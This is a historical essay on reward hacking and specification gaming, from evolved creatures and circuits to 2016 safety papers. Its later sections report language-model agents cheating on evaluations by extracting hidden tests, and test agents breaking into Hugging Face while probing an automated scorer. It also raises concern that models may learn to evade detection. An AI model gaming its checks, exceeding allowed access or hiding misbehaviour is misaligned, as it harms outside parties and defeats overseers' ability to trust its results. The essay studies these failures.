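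The same approach can compensate for a planner with wrong beliefs about the world. Let $C(o,a)$ be a score for taking action $a$ after observation $o$, chosen so that good actions score highly. Let $T(o'\mid o,a)$ be the planner's estimate, however poor, of what it will observe next. Sorg and colleagues set the agent's reward to

$$R(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\max_{a'}C(o',a')$$

The second term subtracts the planner's estimate of future value. When the planner adds that estimate back in, the total is $C(o,a)$, so it takes the good actions even though its model is wrong. The proof requires a separate reward for each combination of observation and action, so the reward function is in effect a list of instructions rather than a statement of the designer's goal.

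Sorg and colleagues treat the agent's reward as a tool for producing behaviour, and a reward that differs from the designer's goal may be the correct choice. This view differs greatly from Sutton's hypothesis that a reward can express any goal. It also differs from the potential-based shaping of Ng and his colleagues, who took care to leave the best policy unchanged. Sorg and colleagues write that the best reward for a limited agent often produces behaviour that the designer's own reward would not have led to, even in the long run.

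They were trying to compensate for limited computing power and inaccurate models, not to close loopholes. Their method takes the designer's reward as given, so any mistake in it remains. The method could even make a loophole easier to reach. Suppose that the designer's reward is 1 for each piece of dirt a vacuum cleaner picks up, minus a small penalty for every action, and that the machine looks only one action ahead. This short-sightedness keeps it from dropping dirt, because the penalty for dropping a piece comes immediately and the reward for picking it up again comes one action later. A program that adjusts the machine's reward to increase the designer's total reward would learn to add a bonus for dropping dirt, and the machine would then drop dirt and pick it up again.

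## Stories told among researchers and left out of papers, 1990s to 2018

Krčah's head-first jumpers, Punch's stacked carbon atoms and Ofria's organisms that stopped copying during a test all reached a wide readership through the collection that Lehman and colleagues released in 2018. Before that, researchers mostly told such stories to each other in laboratories, at conferences and as comic relief during talks. Much of the evidence about loopholes before 2015 therefore depends on how the collection's organisers gathered the stories and how the stories may have changed as people retold them.

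### A call to the mailing lists

The collection grew out of a suggestion Elizabeth Ostrowski made at Michigan State University more than ten years earlier. The organisers asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, and anyone whose contribution they accepted became a co-author. They received more than 90 submissions, from both newcomers and established researchers. The published selection, given as 27 anecdotes in one version and 32 in another, represents the work of over 50 researchers. The number of stories is higher than either count, because the giant lens, the carbon atoms and the rock layouts share a single heading.

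After reading the submissions, the organisers sorted them into four groups. The table counts the headings in the version with 27.

| Group | What happened | Headings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions, or "selection gone wild" | The score differed from what the researcher wanted | 5 | Sims's towers |
| Unintended debugging | Evolution exploited a fault in software or hardware | 6 | Feldt's aircraft brake |
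| Exceeded expectations | Evolution found a legitimate solution that the researcher had not expected | 8 | A six-legged robot that walked on its elbows |
| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | 8 | Tierra's parasites |

Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between the intended score and the actual one is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This claim rests on their experience of the field rather than on the stories they selected. Misspecified fitness is the smallest of the four groups of stories, but that isn't evidence against the claim, because the organisers were choosing good stories rather than a representative sample.

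Whether a story is classed as a legitimate solution or a misspecified score can depend on whether the researcher minded the result. Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms that followed a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense the food beneath them and the turns in the trail, but not its end, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many and receive a small penalty. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly at the end, which would fail on a longer trail. The agents in Ellefsen's experiment also relied on a regularity in the test. Food and poison alternated, so the agents ate every other item, which would fail if the order were random. Lehman and colleagues list the step counter among the legitimate solutions and the alternating eaters among the misspecified scores, presumably because Ellefsen's group wanted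 to study learning and the alternation made learning unnecessary.

### Why the stories stayed out of papers

Lehman and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers did not publish these cases. An exploit usually had nothing to do with the question the researchers were studying, or stopped them from answering it. Many scientists also think surprise is too subjective to belong in a scientific paper. By convention, authors report the final successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often punish those who do otherwise. Someone who fixes a bug and repeats the run can therefore write an accurate paper that doesn't mention the bug.

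Leaving out such a story is reasonable in a single paper. A page about an integration method that the researcher has since replaced would add little to a paper on swimming creatures. But readers who adopt the published method see only the final scoring function, not the failed versions before it, so they may expect to get their own right the first time. Lehman and colleagues advise them to read papers critically and adjust their expectations.

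Other surprises did get into print, sometimes through luck. As a doctoral student, Carole Knibbe told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor that she had found nothing interesting. The only clear signal in her simulations was that genome size varied with the mutation rate, in both the coding and non-coding parts. Duret replied that the non-coding result was a scoop, because no model had predicted it. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, noticed that when genes for cooperation overlapped with essential genes, some simulated organisms kept them even though cooperating reduced their fitness. He thought this was an artefact of the software until colleagues at a laboratory meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature. Both results later led to publications.

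These results were published because somebody recognised the biology in them. A simulated creature that swims by exploiting a numerical integration error resembles nothing in nature, so no biologist would have told the researchers it was an important finding. The published record therefore probably over-represents surprises that looked like biology relative to those that looked like mistakes.

Lehman and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the phenomenon "is nowhere to be found in the academic literature". They concede in their introduction that researchers had published some unexpected results, and their reference list includes the 1999 paper on rock layouts and papers from 2010 and 2013 that they cite for GenProg's tricks. The published cases were scattered among papers on geology, lens design and program repair, which someone evolving a walking robot was unlikely to come across.

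### A move that crashed its opponents

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin that ended with a tournament. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row, a form of tic-tac-toe, on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one used a neural network evolved with an adaptation of SANE, a method that had earlier produced players of the board game Othello. The network received the board position and returned the coordinates of its move.

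The network's output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates. If a unit returns $e^u$, then $u=2$ gives a coordinate of about 7 and $u=10$ gives about 22,000. Evolution produced networks that won many games by making a very distant move at the start. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. At one byte per cell, a square board with sides of 22,000 cells takes 484 megabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

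Against an opponent that didn't crash, the distant move would have wasted a turn. Such moves exist on a board without edges, although Lehman and colleagues call them "non-existent". The fault lay in the opposing programs, which stored the board as a grid even though they were supposed to handle an infinite one. A list of the occupied squares would have taken almost no memory. Whether the network had found a loophole in a score based on wins depends on whether the student wanted a program that was good at five-in-a-row or just one that would win the tournament.

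Miikkulainen ran the class and co-wrote the collection, so the account comes from a witness. But the papers that the collection cites alongside it describe SANE and its use in Othello, and the anecdote omits the student's name and the number of opponents that crashed. The story appears again in a textbook that he co-wrote and announced to an online group in *neuroevolution book* (Miikkulainen, 2025). The short version there matches the earlier one but adds little, since it comes from the same witness.

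### Robots that walked up walls

NERO is a video game in which each player trains a team of simulated robots to fight another player's team. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) explains that the robots' neural networks evolve while the game runs. The player decides what the fitness function rewards while watching the robots. Players put walls in the robots' way to teach them to get around obstacles.

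According to Lehman and colleagues, robots in versions of the video game NERO from before its 2005 release kept evolving a wiggle that carried them straight up walls. The cause was a bug in Torque, the game's commercial physics engine. After the developers fixed it, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

No single designer was to blame in this case, because the player chose the score, the researchers wrote the learning method, and another company supplied the engine with the bug. The 2005 paper warns that agents that can change during a game "might learn idiosyncratic behaviors" and spoil the game for the player, but that warning alone is unlikely to lead a reader to expect robots that climb walls.

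The wording of the anecdote changed after its first release. Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018) quotes the version from that April, in which the loophole was "apparently a little-known bug" in the engine. In a later version, it "resulted from a little-known bug". The NERO team may have confirmed the cause in the meantime, or somebody may just have edited the sentence. Readers of the later version cannot tell that the cause was ever in doubt.

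### Ninety submissions and no denominator

The contributors reported on their own work, and a good story could earn them co-authorship. But most had no obvious reason to invent a mistake of their own, and several could support their accounts with videos. The collection is therefore good evidence that loopholes occurred in many different systems. Sims and Cheney, for instance, wrote their simulators about twenty years apart, and creatures in both evolved to get free energy from errors in the physics.

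"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" (2018), a collection of anecdotes submitted by researchers, doesn't show how often loopholes occurred, because nobody counted the experiments without them. Suppose that 40 of the submissions described loopholes and that the field had run 10,000 experiments by then (both numbers are invented). Those 40 would fit a loophole rate of 0.8 per cent if researchers had submitted half of the loopholes they met (80 in total), or 40 per cent if they had submitted one in a hundred (4,000 in total).

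Researchers also had to notice a loophole before they could report it. In 1996 David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long, so they watched the arm and found that a bug had completely disabled its main motor. The networks had learned to turn the elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. They repeated this until the arm reached the target. Had the trick evolved as quickly as the normal movement, the researchers might have gone on using the faulty simulator, because the arm was still completing its task.

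Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers in the field about how often they are surprised, perhaps with physiological measurements to check the answers. The survey would supply a denominator of sorts, but it would count surprises rather than loopholes. They also say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about evolution, so a veteran might see loopholes often and report no surprise. Estimating the rate of loopholes requires examining every result in a defined set, as Qi and colleagues did with GenProg's patches for 105 bugs.

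### Anecdotes beside the papers

A few of the stories can be compared with papers from the time. The giant lens was twice as good as its rivals in the anecdote, but 23 per cent better in the 2007 figures. Although the abstract describes the accounts as first-hand, Adrian Thompson did not co-write the collection, so the story of his tone detector is someone else's retelling.

In the anecdote, Thompson switched off the parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit, assuming that they did nothing, and was surprised when the circuit got worse. In his own 1997 paper, a program systematically tested the cells one at a time. In the anecdote, evolution "had learned to leverage some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", but Thompson had offered that as only one of two possible explanations, the other being that the unconnected cells acted through the power-supply wiring. Both versions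 agree that cells with no connection to the output affected the circuit.

In the 2018 version of the story about the rock layouts, the experimenters are delighted by the high scores until an expert dismisses the layouts. The story ends there and omits a partial remedy reported in the 1999 paper it quotes, which was to alternate between two scores.

These changes are small, and each could be checked against an older paper. The collection cites no account from the time for the stories about the carbon atoms and the tic-tac-toe tournament. The main events in those stories may well be as accurate as those in Thompson's, but the details are less certain.

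### The network that detected the weather

A much older story has no paper to check it against. In its usual form, the US Army trains a neural network to recognise photographs that contain tanks. The network gets every photograph right but fails on a new set. Somebody then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on a day with different weather, so the network has learned to tell sunshine from cloud. It learned from labelled pictures rather than from a reward, but it also got a perfect score without learning the intended task.

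*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website gwern.net, collects dozens of pages of retellings and looks for their source. The versions disagree on almost every detail:

| Year of telling | The photographs | What the network had learned | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | A wood with and without tanks | Sunshine, which meant a tank | It failed on new pictures of the same wood |
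| 1998 | Trees with and without tanks behind them | Cloud, which meant a tank | It failed on a set that the Pentagon commissioned |
| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Posed pictures or blurred spy pictures | Real tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| 2011 | A forest with and without camouflaged tanks | A difference in how two rolls of film were developed | The researchers noticed within hours |
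| 2012 | A firing range with and without tanks | Morning or afternoon shadows | It detected a tank that was completely hidden |

Another person recalled hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

The 1992 version of the tank story comes from an article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it that year in a book, in nearly the same words but without calling it a legend. Later writers often cite Dreyfus, and the citations go back no further. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman describes his search for the source. He found a widely used set of tank images that seemed a likely source, but ruled it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

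The essay on gwern.net traces the legend to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in Los Angeles. He wrote in a 2013 email that somebody at the talk, about fifty years earlier, had presented a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin recalled saying that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and he suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone had tested this.

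There was a real project of about the right date. Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at the company Philco-Ford worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1962 and 1963. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The project's early studies also included a step that compares each point of an image with its neighbours. In its simplest digital form, with $I(x,y)$ for the brightness at a point, this step computes

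$$4I(x,y)-I(x+1,y)-I(x-1,y)-I(x,y+1)-I(x,y-1)$$

If every point in a photograph becomes brighter by the same amount $b$, the result changes by $4b-4b=0$, so a network that received only these values could not have used such a uniform difference in brightness. It could still have used shadows, because shadows have edges. In the Dreyfus brothers' version, the network detects shadows.

According to the essay's reconstruction, Fredkin's question circulated as a good criticism of neural networks, and at some point people began to repeat it as a finding. Nobody contradicted them, because Kanal's group could not publish its classified results. People who told the story as a finding had to explain how somebody had made it, and their explanations differed until the 1992 version gave later writers one to copy.

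This is plausible, but parts of it are guesswork. There is no proof that the talk Fredkin attended was about Kanal's project, and in his email he was recalling the story fifty years later, after it had become famous. Classified reports could also contain a failure that nobody outside the Army heard about. The essay calls the story "definitely not real as usually told" in one place and says it "probably never happened" in another, and the second wording fits the evidence better.

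A vague source is a reason to doubt a story. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, told two stories of this kind in a 2011 recording. In one, a friend in Italy had trained an early neural network to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one corner of the page differed between the two sets. His friend checked and agreed that the network was using them. Minsky also told the tank story, but said only that it happened at "one of our research institutions".

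A story can also change quickly even when there is a paper to check. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, to see whether people would spot the problem. By June 2017, an article had described it as a network that accidentally learned the wrong thing.

The AI Incident Database lists the tank story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The entry includes a report, the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), which argues that the incident probably never happened.

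## The old cases reclassified as a safety problem, 2016 to 2026

Bird and Layzell presented the evolved radio in 2002 as a result about how new sensors evolve. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, used it as an example of how AI systems might cause accidents, describing it in one sentence as a circuit "tasked to keep time" that had turned into a radio. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wanted other machine learning researchers to take up safety problems that were ready for experiments.

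### A common name

Amodei and colleagues described five such problems, two of which come from a wrong objective. In "reward hacking", the objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats the designer's intent. In "negative side effects", the objective describes the task well enough but ignores everything else, so a robot might knock over a vase while crossing a room. These roughly correspond to a bad measure and an unwritten constraint. Faults in the code count as reward hacking, and Amodei and colleagues wrote that for the agent such a fault is "simply how the environment works".

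"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more mess if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up. Russell and Norvig had described the second loophole in 1995.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rejected the view that bad objectives reflect "failures in competence by individual designers". It argued that it was more useful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard to choose, and listed six. Older cases fit at least four of them.

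| Cause | Example from 2016 | Older case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can check only part of the goal | A robot closes its eyes to the mess | Tests that checked a sorted list only for order |
| Complicated systems contain bugs | An agent runs its own code from inside a video game | Sims's jumpers and the collision fault |
| A measure stops tracking success once something optimises it (Goodhart's law) | A robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain | Semblance and the absurd rock layouts |
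| Something physical has to compute the reward | A game-playing agent tampers with the score sensor | The program that deleted the answer files |

The other two causes are rewards that rely on concepts a program has learned, and objectives that reinforce themselves. For instance, an advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them even more popular.

The list is better evidence that loopholes are common than that they are one problem. A robot that closes its eyes and a bug in the scoring code need different repairs, and Amodei and colleagues offered ten partial remedies. Some resemble things people had already tried. Combining several rewards is much like the geologists' alternation between two scores, and a reward function that searches for cases it has scored wrongly recalls Hillis's evolving test lists. A cap on the total reward would stop a vacuum cleaner from earning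 extra reward by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. If the cap is the 1 kilogram of dirt on the floor at the start, dumping and cleaning it 48 times earns no more than cleaning it once. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes.

Their argument for a general approach is stronger for side effects. Almost any robot should avoid knocking over furniture, so a program that learns this on one task could apply it to another, but a fix for the falling towers doesn't help a program design a lens.

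Amodei and colleagues agreed with earlier researchers that the objective was wrong but, unlike them, did not infer that its designer was incompetent. They conceded that in the relatively simple systems of 2016, designers could often correct such problems by trial and error without much harm. They expected this to become harder as agents grew more complex and acted over longer periods.

### The boat that went in circles

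OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, followed in December. They had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. They had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

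Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had gone in circles 18 years earlier, and both pairs of researchers blamed the reward function. Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game, but also took it as a sign that people often cannot specify exactly what they want and settle for something easier to measure.

Blame is harder to assign in this case. The makers of CoastRunners wrote the score for people, and most people playing a racing game try to finish the race. The researchers then used the same score as the reward for a program that had no tendency to finish. The geologists had done something similar with semblance.

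Clark and Amodei suggested having the program imitate human players, asking people to rate its play, or training it on many games so that it could infer that finishing usually matters. They warned that the last method could backfire, because a program that learned from racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty might apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous.

### Back to evolutionary computation

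Joel Lehman, first author on the 2018 collection of anecdotes, introduced the new vocabulary to his own field in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019). He took the five problems from 2016 and imagined that evolution had produced the cleaning robot's controller. His representative example of reward hacking was Sims's towers.

Lehman's description of normal practice would have been familiar in the 1990s. A researcher writes an intuitive fitness function, gets an absurd result and patches the function, which may lead to another exploit and another patch. In a simulation this wastes little more than time. But the method depends on failures being safe, and if a robot evolves in an office with people in it, even the first fitness function must not cause harm.

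He also noted that evolutionary robotics had mostly avoided side effects by design. A typical simulated world contained only a robot, some walls and whatever the task required, so the robot had nothing valuable to break. This made patching look more adequate than it would have in a room with valuable objects in it.

Lehman thought that safety research and evolutionary computation could help each other. Safety researchers had methods for learning objectives from human demonstrations or ratings, and small test worlds in which a program could do something catastrophic. Evolutionary researchers had algorithms that look for many different solutions instead of a single best one. Anh Nguyen and his colleagues had already used such an algorithm to produce varied images that a vision network confidently misidentified. Lehman proposed evolving difficult situations in the same way to test robots before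 anyone relied on them, which would make evolution's tendency to find flaws useful.

Safety researchers mostly worried about systems that optimise an explicit objective. Much of artificial life has no such objective, and he did not know whether the researchers' plans would apply to something that emerged from a world like Ray's.

### Ingenuity and its flip side

The other common name, "specification gaming", spread with a post from DeepMind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples.

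In one case, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. If both blocks are 3 centimetres tall, that face is 3 centimetres above the table whether the red block is stacked correctly or lying upside down on the table. Both earn the same reward and flipping is easier, so the arm learned to flip the block. Krakovna and colleagues explained that a better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They added that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

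Krakovna and colleagues wrote that such a result is a good sign for someone developing learning algorithms, because the program found a new way to reach the stated objective, but a failure for someone who wants the blocks stacked. This view accommodates both the admiration common in artificial life and the engineer's complaint. They also kept the main claim of the designer's-error view, that the cause is a misspecified task and not a flaw in the learning algorithm.

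However, they argued that a simulator bug causes trouble because the designer has made a false assumption about the environment, and that designers make such assumptions about real systems too. One simulated robot that was learning to walk exploited a bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The real world has no simulator bugs, but someone who builds a program to manage traffic might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

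Krakovna and colleagues also pointed out that better algorithms make specification harder. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate exploit and produce something close to what the designer wanted. An unchanged objective that has worked for years can therefore fail when a stronger algorithm finds the exploit, which makes it odd to call the failure a mistake by the person who wrote the objective.

Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* is an essay by a researcher whose simulated cheetah appears on DeepMind's list. It observes that researchers are proud when a program solves a task in any way at all, and that this pride can hide the trouble the same behaviour would cause in use. The essay also argues that the reality gap, meaning the differences between a simulator and the world, stops many exploits from working on a physical robot. An agent that handles email or bank accounts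 has no such protection, because it works directly in software.

### The textbook drops the fixed objective

In the fourth edition of their textbook, also published in 2020, Russell and Norvig still warn about the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. In earlier editions, the designer supplied an objective and a good agent maximised it, but Russell and Norvig now allow that a machine may have to act for people without being certain what those people want.

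Suppose a vacuum cleaner is deciding whether to dump its dirt and clean it up again. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that its owner would like this, which would be worth 10 points, and a 20 per cent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −30 points. Dumping the dirt without asking has an expected value of $0.8\times10-0.2\times30=2$. If it asks first and she can refuse, the expected value is $0.8\times10+0.2\times0=8$, so it should ask. If it were certain that she wanted dirt collected, it would see no increase in expected value from asking.

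This approach is still based on the old warning that people write bad measures, but the program no longer simply maximises the number it receives. It still relies on an owner who understands what she is approving. She would notice a heap of dirt on the carpet, but it took a careful reader to reject the GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test.

### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the term. They compare a true reward, which reflects what the designer cares about, with a proxy, which is the reward the program optimises. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

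$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score but makes the real result worse. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher score never makes the real result worse.

Their main example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The numbers below are the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

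| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The two never rank a pair of choices in opposite ways |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the other two rooms on the proxy, 1 to 0, but is really worth 1 against their 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms really are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy, 2 to 1, but are really worth 2.5 against 3 |

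Leaving out the kitchen is therefore safe in the first case, but only if the robot either always or never cleans each room. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A plan to clean only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A plan to clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9, so the worse plan scores higher on the proxy.

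Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the program can choose any policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one treats all policies as equally good. An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so in any other case, some small change in those frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. In the house, one such change is to clean the attic slightly less often and the kitchen more often.

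The problem remains even when considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. But if the program chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable and doesn't rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The reward hypothesis concerns whether a suitable reward exists, while the theorem by Skalse and colleagues concerns rewards that are nearly right. The theorem undermines the hope that designers can safely simplify an objective by leaving out details. Skalse and colleagues still trace the problem to a mismatch between what the designer wants and what the designer writes. But if almost every simplification is hackable, a hackable reward is only weak evidence that its designer was incompetent.

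Harmless proxies can fail the test too. A robot that maximises the proxy 1, 1, 0 will clean the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 out of a possible 3, and will never have to compare the two plans above. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts complicated policies that have a low proxy score but excellent results, which a program is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They also say that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

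### Loopholes found by language-model agents

Many recent cases involve language-model agents that write code and operate computers. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the company's more capable models were better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and reward functions. Krakovna and colleagues had expected this of better algorithms.

People also began to collect examples to raise awareness of AI risk, whereas the 2018 collection had been a celebration of evolution's creativity. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered a bounty for compelling, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions in about five weeks and gave awards to nine. Neither collection shows how often such behaviour occurs.

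METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in about 1 to 2 per cent of its test cases for one OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* (2025). In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better result. In some cases the model had extracted hidden tests or expected answers.

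METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
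| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

How evaluators count cheating affects a model's success rate. A hypothetical model that solves four tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on four would score 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the tasks it cheated on are left out and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have done the task properly. METR did not consider any of its three estimates robust.

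"Cheating" had been a joke among people who evolved creatures, but METR used it as a technical category with a scoring rule. METR was also less willing than earlier researchers to assume that somebody would notice an exploit. It was reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected it. But METR wrote that it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection, which Ofria's organisms had already evolved to do.

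A more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI initially said the agents had done this to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for METR and described their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports their finding that the agents already had ways to cheat on the problems and were trying to get an automated evaluation system to accept the results. The break-in became part of the agents' research into how to exploit that system.

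The program that deleted GenProg's answer files did so by accident, and the researchers could explain the perfect scores from the scoring code. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators also had to explain why the agents had looked for the scorer. Shortly before, according to The Decoder, METR had called for investigators to ask what "motives" lay behind serious incidents and how training and deployment had produced them.

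This is a bigger break with the designer's-error view than anything in the 2016 paper. METR's question allows for a fault in the trained system itself, such as a tendency it picked up in training and brings to new tasks. But METR still looks for the origin of that tendency in the developer's choices, as an engineer in the 1990s would have.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation behind the August findings and restricted it to one week of a two-month episode. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although it was one of the models involved. Wijk said that the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, which was "very credulous".

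Mother Jones also quotes a post in which Cotra wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression, but people were unlikely to call this incident harmless and amusing.

### What remains of the case for ordinary bugs

Several of these writers accept parts of the view that loopholes are only ordinary bugs, though none argues for the whole of it. Krakovna and colleagues say that the learning algorithm is not to blame, and that a loophole does not matter to someone who is only testing whether an algorithm can solve hard problems. Amodei and colleagues write that if an advertising system has a bad feedback loop, its owners can replace the system after losing some revenue. As late as 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

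A similar argument applies to the cases from 2026. Mother Jones reports that some of the cybersecurity problems OpenAI set were impossible, so an agent could score well on those only by cheating. The obvious fix is for the test designers to remove those problems. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task, which designers can change too, can affect how often a model cheats.

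The main objection is that repairing a test afterwards works only if somebody notices the exploit and the damage is small. Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and OpenAI could not undo the break-in by fixing it. Repairing a test may also leave the model's tendency to cheat unchanged. Researchers could check this by giving the same model solvable problems with clear instructions. If the cheating almost disappeared, bad test design would explain most of it. If the model kept cheating, they would have to look for the cause in its training.

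## Why practitioners treated loopholes as routine

Lehman wrote in 2019 that nearly everyone in evolutionary computation had seen a sensible-looking fitness function produce absurd behaviour. Most patched the objective and went back to work instead of making loopholes a subject of research. At least six reasons are possible, and several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what researchers did.

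| Possible reason | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Failures did little harm | Researchers paid more attention when a failure could hurt someone |
| Patches worked, because weak search ran out of loopholes | Most projects needed only one or two patches |
| Designers blamed themselves | Each account names a particular slip and goes no further |
| Journals wanted solved problems | People discussed the general problem where no reviewer could object |
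| The cases were spread over many fields | Researchers connected cases within their own field and missed the rest |
| People knew the general problem as one about institutions | Researchers did not apply what they knew about bad incentives to programs |

The evidence for why practitioners treated loopholes as routine consists of a few first-hand statements and inferences from what they did. Any explanation also has to account for a famous mathematician having described the general problem in print in 1960.

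### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted.

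Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for its users to interrupt it effectively, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

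Norbert Wiener cited checkers (draughts) programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training as evidence that machines could outdo their designers. Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known such program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

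This is an early form of the designer's-error view, and it is correct but incomplete. Sims's towers followed from his rules in this sense. But Wiener, who had not claimed that machines have a will, worried that a programmer might not foresee what an instruction leads to, or might find out too late.

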